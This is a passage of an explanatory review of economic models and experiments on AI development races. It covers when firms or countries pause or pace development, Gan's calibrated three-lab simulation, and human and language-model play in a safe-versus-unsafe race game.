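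This suggests that if existing systems stay dangerous, firms will pause only when they expect something to make those systems safer during the pause. In the second model, the advancing safety threshold makes them safer. The threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. This assumption may be too optimistic if most safety research takes place at the companies that are pausing, and too pessimistic if those companies move staff from capability work to safety.

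### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies usually have more advanced systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new system stays hidden for a fixed lag and only then becomes visible, earns money and adds to the hazard. A firm that has agreed to pace its development can therefore secretly go at full speed for that long before its rival notices. By then it has a lead that its rival can't close by racing.

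The lag matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the values used above and safety at half speed, these are the longest lags at which the firms can still sustain pacing:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | 1.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.1 years |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years |
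| 15% a year or more | Pacing works at any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside AI evaluator such as METR work inside the company. They assume that a hidden system adds no hazard until its developer releases it, which is questionable because training and testing can also go wrong. If unreleased systems are dangerous, outside evaluators may help find problems as well as reassure rivals.

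### If the trailing firm added hazard too

Both papers assume frontier risk, so two level firms are no more dangerous than one. Switching to every-contestant risk has mixed effects.

Fudenberg and Koh give part of the answer in an online appendix to the first paper. If every firm that is still developing adds to the hazard, the ceiling depends only on the hazard that the last firm would create by itself. Suppose the initial hazard of 20 percent a year in the example with the growing prize comes from two firms at 10 percent each. The last firm to stop faces only half the hazard, so the ceiling rises from 3.5 years to 5.2. If both firms keep developing until then, the probability of disaster rises from 78 percent to 97 percent.

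In the simpler case, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If each firm also adds a constant hazard h for as long as it keeps developing, then continuing for a short time dt multiplies the firm's expected future profit by about 1 + (α − h)dt. The rival's choices multiply that profit by a separate factor, which the firm can't influence. The firm should therefore stop immediately if h is above α and never stop if h is below α, whatever its rival does, so detection and trust no longer affect its decision.

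Suppose α is 50 percent a year, β is 25 percent, and the total hazard is 80 percent. If the hazard depends only on the frontier, two firms that can observe each other both stop immediately, because 80 is more than 50. If each firm instead contributes 40 percentage points of the hazard, neither ever stops, because 40 is less than 50, and disaster is certain. Both would have been better off stopping, as they would be at any total hazard above 25 percent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and firms can't solve it by watching each other if they can only stop permanently.

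Restraint by a single firm also becomes more useful. At 60 percent each, a firm would stop even if its rival never would, because stopping would remove half of the hazard. Under frontier risk, the same firm would achieve nothing by stopping alone. A company that says it can't make anyone safer by dropping out is implicitly assuming either that frontier risk applies or that its rivals would take more risks if it left.

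In the second paper's model, the threat of future racing can still keep firms cooperating. Suppose each firm adds half of a constant total hazard whenever its own system is above the safety threshold. Racing together is as dangerous as before, so the lower cutoff for the total hazard doesn't change. But a firm that slows down alone removes only its own half, so the upper cutoff doubles to 2(1 − g)α. With safety at half speed and the values in the earlier table, both racing and pacing are then possible between 5 and 30 percent a year, instead of between 5 and 15. Firms could still cooperate at every hazard rate where they could before, but they could also fail to cooperate at more of those rates.

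### A pact between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries whose AI programmes both add hazard. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from a system that automates software engineering for AI to one that outperforms human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind but would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods and has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes.

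If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause capability work at the start but continue safety research, it falls to 27 percent for a twelve-month pause and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone would lower it almost as much, to 29 percent, but the follower would have caught up by the end, so a longer pause needs an agreement.

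Restraint by the leader alone can also raise the overall risk. If there is no follower, a monthly limit on the leader's risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, but if a follower is racing, the same limit raises the overall probability from 80 percent to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and the follower uses that time to bring its own systems to the same stage.

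The difficulty with an agreement is that either country might cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both observe, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for a race. If an inspector catches the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q)

where q is the probability of getting caught in time. This requires q to be at least 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss two out of three attempts.

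The time to catch a cheat shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep installing computer chips, so a secret programme that starts later can run faster. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but after a year of pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. With Gan's figures, inspections cost more than the pact is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, the countries can sustain the pact until month 31.8, but if they cost twice as much, it can't begin.

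Those dates come from an example in which a race carries only a 40 percent risk. With the 80 percent risk of the main scenario, there is also a date before which the countries cannot sustain the pact. If the leader catches the follower cheating early in the pause, it has to either let the follower get ahead or restart a race that will probably kill everyone. Restarting would recover a share of strategic control that Gan values at 2, but a 20 percent chance of survival reduces that value to 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs. The leader would therefore rather keep waiting, so the follower can cheat without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The countries can then sustain the pact until month 10.4.

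These dates make the 2.3 percent figure hard to reach. The countries would have to get through the first six months with no way to deter cheating, and by month 11 the inspections would cost more than they were willing to pay. A pause that ended then would leave a risk of more than 27 percent, though that is far below 80 percent. The pact would also fail early if the danger were lower. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25 percent risk, a race between the countries carries 28 percent, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But a pause is then worth so little to the countries that the pact lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if inspections cost half as much.

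Countries that are closer together in the race have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader, with as much computing power, could catch up 4.4 months after a pause starts. In the example with the 40 percent risk, this is too short for any pact unless inspections become cheaper. An agreement in that example can also last longer if it commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation more valuable and moves the agreement's last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

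The payoffs are assumptions, and the value assigned to a temporary lead may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but still loses because the leader restarts with far more computing power and finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat and the pact might last longer.

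The benefits of pausing depend even more on how the race ends. Gan's main results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk. The same pause leaves a 79 percent risk if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, because the follower's safety research is slower and the leader's success doesn't protect anyone from the follower's systems.

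## A calibrated simulation of three racing labs

Gan has built several models on the same account of AI development, including the two-country race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies that account to three companies competing for commercial leadership. Each company's work adds to a hazard that all of them bear. With the simulation's numbers, a race of nearly six years is far safer than one of 18 months, even though the hazard has longer to accumulate. The labs build up safety knowledge over time, so in a slower race they have more of it when they reach the most dangerous levels of capability.

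### How the hazard rises and falls

The race covers the same stretch of development as the one between two countries, from automated software engineering to an AI that outperforms human scientists. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 along the way, at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is a lab's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that the lab spends on capability research. Because of the square root, a lab has to quadruple its research computing to double its speed. The factor φ(F) represents AI's help to researchers, which grows tenfold over the race. At full speed, with x at 50 percent, a lab takes 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

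Each lab also spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, which adds to a stock of safety knowledge S at a steady 0.086 a month. If there were only one lab, the hazard rate would be

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

where h and k are state and step hazard, as before, but measured without any safety knowledge. Adding 0.086 to S multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−0.086), so each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of it. With three labs, each contributes a third of the hazard it would create in this formula. Three labs moving at the same speed are therefore as dangerous together as one lab would be alone.

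At full speed, capability grows faster than safety knowledge. In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan calculates that the hazard rate rises from about 0.5 percent a month at the start to 120 percent a month at the end. A hazard rate can exceed 100 percent because it is not a probability. If the final rate lasted for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

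Four of the inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". The table marks them as example figures.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Race duration at full speed | 18 months | Example figure |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | Example figure |
| Risk under regulation | 40% | Example figure |
| Number of labs | 3 | Example figure |
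| Computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Assumption |
| Type of hazard at full speed | Half state, half step | Assumption |
| Hazard in the second half of the climb in capability | Three-quarters of the total | Assumption |
| Prize for commercial leadership | Half of the labs' combined value | Assumption |
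| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumption |
| Safety learning | Removes 8.3% of later hazard each month | Fitted to the 40% risk |
| Reward for a head start | Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08 | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50% research |

The full-speed race's 18-month length and 75 percent risk are therefore inputs to the model. Its results show what would change if the labs followed a common rule, or if there were more labs.

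The 40 percent figure matters most for whether delay helps. In the original example, it applies to a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan chose the rate of safety learning so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk to this level, and therefore assumed in the model that time makes AI safer.

### The value of a month

Gan uses the term "value of a month" for the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which removes hazard. But it also spends longer at that level, which adds state hazard. The value of a month is the hazard removed minus the hazard added. As a formula, it is

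V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

where H′(x) is the rate at which cumulative hazard rises with the research share, and τ(x) is the rate at which a higher share saves months.

At the racing pace, the knowledge gained from another month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108, while the longer exposure raises it by 0.026. The net reduction is 0.083, allowing for rounding, which would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

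The calculation is simpler for a short pause. Let σ be the rate of safety learning, A the cumulative hazard still to come, and w the monthly state hazard of the lab's current systems. If the lab resumes the same schedule afterwards, the pause is worth

σA − w

per month. At the start of the full-speed race, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The value falls over time because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and because the systems in use become more dangerous. Gan finds that it turns negative after 15.9 months. A pause in the last two months of the race would therefore raise the risk, unless the lab moved its research computing to safety, in which case it would help for a few weeks longer.

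Without safety learning, an extra month has negative value for the race as a whole because it only adds exposure. Neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would then want to slow down. If the full-speed race still carried a 75 percent risk, cutting the research share until the race took 30 months would raise the risk to about 80 percent.

The value is also negative if state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard, even when safety research works well. The cumulative hazard is then

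H = h(1 − e^(−σT))/σ

and one more month is worth −he^(−σT), which is always below zero. With h at 1 percent a month and learning at the baseline rate, an 18-month race carries a risk of 8.7 percent and a 69-month race 10.9 percent. Safety knowledge still reduces the hazard, but it grows at the same rate whether the labs hurry or not, and no more dangerous systems lie ahead for it to make safer. The fastest race is then the safest.

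In the baseline model with full-speed risk held at 75 percent, slowing slightly from the racing pace has no benefit once each month of safety research removes only about 2 percent of later hazard, instead of 8.3 percent. At that rate, a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk only to 67 percent. Someone who expects so little from a pause has no reason to want a slightly slower race, though a much longer delay could still help.

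### Why the labs race

Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole race. If a catastrophe happens, every lab loses everything. If not, each lab keeps its existing business, and one of them also wins the prize. Lab n's expected payoff is

survival probability × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

where T is the lab's own arrival date, r the monthly discount rate, B the value of its existing business, Π the prize and p its chance of winning it. A lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

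Suppose first that a rule makes all three labs use the same research share. Slowing down together doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so the only loss from another month is the 0.25 percent discount. The labs would want the rule to slow them until the value of another month had fallen to that level.

A lab that slows down alone faces a different calculation. Its own systems create only a third of the hazard, so the delay removes only V/3. The lab pays the full discount of 0.25 percent and also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent. It slows down only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 percent. In general, racing labs settle where

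V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value. Racing labs therefore require a month of delay to remove 33 times as much hazard as they would under a common rule.

These are the results:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Race duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
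| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month figure depends on the labs' impatience. The value of a month is still positive at that pace, so an even slower race would be safer, but the labs would rather have their profits sooner. If they never advanced beyond their initial systems, the hazard would fade as safety knowledge grew, and the total risk would be under 3 percent. The common rule also maximises only the labs' own payoffs, so it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

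The labs can cut their research share by a factor of about 800 and take less than four times as long because computing power continues to double every six months. By month 69, computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is more than the labs used for research at the start of the full-speed race. It may be unrealistic to expect investors to keep paying for this growth while the labs do almost no capability research.

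The outcome also depends on the reward for a head start. If that reward were half as strong, racing labs would use only 8 percent of their computing power for research, and the race would take 29 months with a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as strong, they would use all the computing power not reserved for safety for research and finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent risk.

Gan finds that open source could slow the labs to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all three labs and add to the hazard from each. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, so part of the incentive to race would remain. Foreign rivals could also use what the labs published.

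### More labs, or one careful lab

The effect of adding labs depends on what happens to each lab's hazard. In the main version, adding a lab reduces the contribution of each, so that the total stays the same unless the labs change their behaviour. In the other version, each lab's contribution stays at the level it has in the three-lab race, and a new lab adds its own on top. The equations give these probabilities of catastrophe:

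| Labs | Same total hazard at a given pace | Same hazard per lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 53% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% |
| 5 | 81% | 87% |

When the total is fixed, the risk rises only because the labs race harder. Two labs use 11 percent of their computing power for research and take almost 28 months. Four or five labs use the maximum of 95 percent.

When the hazard per lab is fixed, the labs speed up and then slow down as their number grows. Each lab would use about a third of its computing power for research in a race of two, half in a race of three, and about a third in a race of five. With more competitors, each lab is less likely to win the prize, so the prize matters less relative to the business it would keep anyway. The total risk still rises from three labs to five, because the extra labs add more hazard than the slower pace removes.

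In the race that ended at the first random success, the number of identical contestants didn't affect the total hazard, because each extra contestant also shortened the race. In this simulation, an extra lab adds to the total hazard because each lab's hazard counts until that lab finishes, and the extra lab doesn't make the others finish sooner.

If one of the three labs slows to 0.06 percent research on its own, the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. Most of this reduction comes from removing nearly all of that lab's third of the hazard, which would lower the risk to about 61 percent if its rivals kept going at the same speed. The rest comes from the rivals slowing from 50 percent research to 35 percent. The total reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

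Milder restraint by one lab has a similar relative effect. If it cuts research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same. Gan warns that rivals might not slow down in response if the prize were different. With three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's existing business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

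### The prize and the shared danger

Labs race faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Together, these two causes account for the whole difference between the 75 percent risk in the race and the 6 percent risk under the common rule. How much each contributes is harder to determine.

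If the prize went to a lab at random, so that being early didn't help, the labs would cut research to 0.33 percent and the risk would fall to 12 percent. This would close 91 percent of the gap, which suggests that the prize causes almost all of it.

But the labs could still compete for the prize while each counts all the harm from its own hazard, as it might if it were liable for the others' losses. They would then use 3.1 percent of their computing power for research, and the risk would be 33 percent. By this calculation, removing the externality closes 61 percent of the gap, and competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 39 percent.

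The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. When a lab counts only a third of the hazard from its own speed, each benefit of speed carries three times as much weight in its decision. The prize then adds 7.5 percentage points to the value a month must have before the lab will slow down, compared with 2.5 points when the lab counts its hazard in full. Neither cause alone would make labs spend half their computing power on research.

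The prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. This result depends partly on how Gan set up the model. Discounting and the externality could not fully explain why labs would devote half their computing power to research, so Gan fitted the reward for a head start to account for the rest. The 91 percent figure for removing the prize first ranges from 69 to 96 percent when Gan changes the other inputs one at a time.

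### A 25 percent risk

Many people would consider 75 percent too high an estimate of the risk at full speed, so Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent, changing the other fitted inputs to match. A twelve-month pause at the start then lowers the risk to 10 percent, compared with 40 percent in the original calculation.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
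| Race duration under the common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Value of a month at the racing pace | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk if being early doesn't help to win the prize | 12% | 10% |
| Risk if each lab counts all of its own hazard | 33% | 8% |
| Prize's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk level, slowing down still helps, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The externality explains slightly more of the gap than the prize does, since making labs count each other's losses lowers the risk to 8 percent, while removing the contest alone lowers it to 10. At the higher level, the prize explains more. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk to 12 percent, while making labs count each other's losses lowers it only to 33.

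If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the model cannot reproduce labs that choose 50 percent research. Delay then removes so little hazard that impatience and the externality alone would make the labs go faster than that.

### Short races and state hazard

The model also fails to reproduce the assumed race if that race would take less than about 13 months at full speed. In a shorter race with the same total risk, each month of exposure is more dangerous. In a nine-month race, the extra exposure from a month of delay adds 0.064 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.026 in the 18-month race, while the benefit of extra knowledge is almost the same.

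Delay still lowers the risk in this nine-month race, but the value of a month peaks at 16 percent research and then falls. If its rivals used 50 percent, a lab would do better by either slowing almost to zero or going as fast as possible, so 50 percent cannot be an equilibrium.

If Gan keeps the baseline reward for a head start instead of fitting a new one, the labs in the nine-month race use 95 percent of their computing power for research. They finish in seven months with a 77 percent risk. A common rule would lengthen the race to 63 months and lower the risk to 10 percent. In a race that would take 36 months at full speed, the labs use 33 percent of their computing power for research, and the risk is 66 percent.

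A race of less than 13 months is quite plausible. The forecasts Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months for this stretch of development, although they also leave a 10 percent chance that it takes several years or more. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the forecasters now allow for the time needed to train models with new methods, which makes very fast progress less likely.

The proportion of state hazard has a similar limit. The baseline attributes half of the full-speed hazard to state hazard. If the proportion is above about 79 percent, no reward for a head start makes labs choose 50 percent research. Faster races don't become safer above this limit, although state hazard makes long races dangerous. Even if all the hazard were state hazard, another month at the racing pace would still be worth about 6 percent, because most of the hazard comes from the later systems, and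 a lab that slows down throughout the race has more safety knowledge when it reaches them.

### Fixed safety effort

The labs in the model can't choose how much safety research to do. Gan holds it at 5 percent because the payoff includes no income from customers during the race. A lab that could choose would therefore move computing power from its customers to safety researchers without lowering its payoff.

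Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but labs respond by racing faster. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk is still 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when the same safety effort is combined with a common rule on speed. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no speed limit, wouldn't slow the race.

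More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it were 25 percent more productive, the full-speed risk would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. Racing labs would use some of that extra safety to go faster, and the risk would end up at 66 percent.

A regulator who could hold the pace of capability research constant would get more from the additional safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab that diverts computing power from its customers to this work, mostly early in the race. If customers receive 11.5 percent less service over the race, the risk falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, without delaying any advance in capability.

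The model may also be wrong about how labs divide their computing power. Gan reports that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, whereas the model assumes 55 percent. If labs use a larger share for research but still take 18 months, none of the results for the three-lab race change. If the larger share also makes them faster, the risk rises, reaching 79 percent when research uses 75 percent of computing power.

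### The same pace throughout

Keeping the research share constant puts almost all of the delay before the halfway point in capability. Under the common rule that allows twelve months' delay, the labs reach that point about 26 months into the race, 11 months later than at full speed. The second half then takes just under four months, compared with three at full speed. Even in the 69-month race, the second half takes less than five months.

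AI Futures Project criticises constant shares on the grounds that time is worth more late in the race, when the danger is greater and smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan tests this claim by comparing twelve-month pauses at different dates. During each pause, the lab moves its capability computing to safety research, and afterwards it follows the original schedule a year late.

With safety learning as in the baseline, pausing at the start of the race is best and lowers the risk from 75 percent to 15 percent. It remains best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the race. Starting the pause later, at month 9.2, is best only if half of the safety knowledge also becomes useless as systems change. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

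In these tests, how the labs use the time affects the risk more than when they get it. A constant research share that delays the finish by twelve months leaves a 47 percent risk, about three times the risk with the baseline pause at the start. The pause is safer mainly because it moves computing power to safety research, whereas under the common rule the labs use that computing power to serve customers.

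Labs that choose one share for the whole race also can't respond to a rival's progress. A real lab might start slowly and speed up if a competitor gets ahead, or slow down if a rival slows down. Gan acknowledges that such strategies could change both the racing pace and the benefit of coordination.

### After the finish

Gan counts each lab's hazard only until that lab finishes. If the hazard continues after that, the total risk is higher for every race, but by different amounts.

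Suppose that the final systems stay in use, nobody develops stronger ones, and safety research continues at its usual pace. The monthly state hazard is about 60 percent at the end of the 18-month race, 21 percent at the end of the 30-month race and 0.7 percent at the end of the 69-month race. It then falls as safety knowledge grows. Including this later hazard raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to almost 100 percent in the fastest race, from 47 percent to more than 95 percent in the middle one, and from 6 percent to 14 percent in the slowest.

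## Experiments with people and language models in race games

The labs in Gan's simulation always choose the option with the highest payoff. Researchers have paid people to play a simple race game to see what they do when speed and safety conflict, and language models have since played the same game.

### The original race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, devised the game from which these experiments descend. In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe player advances one step and an unsafe player, in the main examples, 1.5 steps. The players also divide an income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a safe player pays 1 for its precautions. Two safe players therefore earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. The first to complete W steps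 wins a prize B, which the players share if they finish together. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one who is unsafe half the time loses everything with probability p/2. (The game also allows for catching unsafe players, which the figures here leave out.)

The more rounds a race takes, the less the prize adds to the payoff per round. Suppose the prize, B, is 10,000 and p is 60 percent. If a safe player needs 100 rounds to finish, a player who is always unsafe against a safe rival earns an average of 61 a round after allowing for the risk, while two safe players earn 51 each. If a safe player needs a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and the unsafe player earns 0.97 while two safe players earn about 1 each. In simulations where players tend to copy whoever earns more, unsafe development becomes dominant in the short race and rare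 in the long one.

A longer race is safer here only because it spreads the prize over more rounds. The probability of disaster depends on the share of rounds a player plays unsafely, so a player who is unsafe half the time runs the same risk over a hundred rounds as over a million.

In a short race, the prize is nearly all that matters. If unsafe development is v times as fast, two safe players each earn B/(2W) a round from the prize, and two unsafe players each expect (1 − p)vB/(2W). Both players are better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe development spreads only if it does better than unsafe development against an even mix of the two, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3v). With v at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, players end up unsafe even though they would all be better off if everyone were safe. With five players, the upper threshold rises to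 94 percent, because a single unsafe player can take the prize from all the others.

Those results assume that every player is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less unsafe development when a few players have many rivals and most have few.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race, with the same payoffs per round and a prize of 100 tokens, worth £2. They could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. Depending on the group, a winner that had always been unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all its earnings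 from the race. A winner that had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The loser kept its income from the rounds and faced no risk.

Over nine rounds, the average length, the expected earnings in tokens are:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
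| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair does far better if both players are safe. But each player is tempted to be unsafe just once, because one unsafe round is enough to beat an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one round carries a risk of less than 7 percent.

From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later. Its members chose unsafe development more often in a simple comparison, but 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The difference is not statistically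 significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. Participants' attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played.

The rival's last choice was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe, in a regression that controlled for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This may overstate how much players react to each other, because some pairs are more reckless than others. In a model that gave each pair its own baseline, the effect was much smaller and just short of statistical significance.

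The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players chose safe development in the previous round, each full step that a player is behind raises its odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third. But if the player chose unsafe development in the previous round, being ahead goes with more unsafe play. Regressions that don't separate these cases show no clear effect of position. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

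### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. They call these frontier models, although five of the seven come from their developers' smaller, cheaper ranges. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were fairly cautious, at 22 and 33 percent.

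The table shows how often players chose unsafe development at each maximum risk. The first row comes from a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Players | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
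| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the simulation at the lowest risk, where it acted unsafely in nearly every round, and at the highest, where it almost never did.

A model can play very differently from people even when its average is close to theirs. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both beginning with two safe choices, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the sample had 340 people but only 60 games' worth of play for each model, and the people played against strangers while the models played against copies of themselves.

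It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. A small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Instructions also strongly affect play. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are therefore poor evidence of how an AI company would behave, even one that let AI make its decisions.

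Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, with the leader taking the prize and tied leaders sharing it. If k of N companies are safe, each earns

safe: 4/(k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1

unsafe: 6/(k + 1.5(N − k))

per round. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Neither result isolates the effect of having more rivals, because the income of 4 has to stretch further. Companies that are all safe earn 0.33 each per round when there are three of them, nothing when there are four, and lose 0.2 when there are five.

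With GPT-5-nano, companies in last place played unsafely 33 percent of the time and leaders 20 percent, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. Under risk-seeking instructions, leaders played unsafely more often than companies in last place, at 63 percent versus 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because unsafe play puts companies in the lead.

### What the games can say about duration

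In both experiments, a race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each round after that. The expected length is nine rounds, but Fernández Domingos and Han mistakenly told participants to expect ten. The races they ran averaged 9.6. Players never know which round will be the last, so they can't plan to be reckless only in that round.

This rule also means that unsafe play puts a player ahead without changing the expected length of the race. In the original game, an unsafe player reaches the finish in fewer rounds. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would rush to shorten a dangerous period.

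The risk also does not build up over time. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds faces a 30 percent risk whether the race lasted five rounds or twenty. All the groups played under the same stopping rule, so neither experiment compares people who expected a short race with people who expected a long one. The prize came to about 11 tokens per round, which made every race short by the original game's definition.

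Both experiments test an unusually narrow form of winner-only risk, in which a disaster caused by the winner harms only the winner. As Pham and colleagues explain, a company that ends behind never faces the random draw for disaster. Losing can therefore protect a player, which it cannot do when a disaster ruins everyone, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always unsafe. A player who is also always unsafe ties and can expect 6.8 tokens over nine rounds. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 tokens.

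### A race with a shared hazard

No published experiment seems to combine a race for a prize with a hazard that every contestant adds to. The closest experiment with human players is probably in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992), where players shared a resource that they might destroy but did not race to finish first. When the theory predicted a substantial chance of destruction, they destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly. Even when the game had a completely safe equilibrium with nearly the best possible returns, the players did not settle on it.

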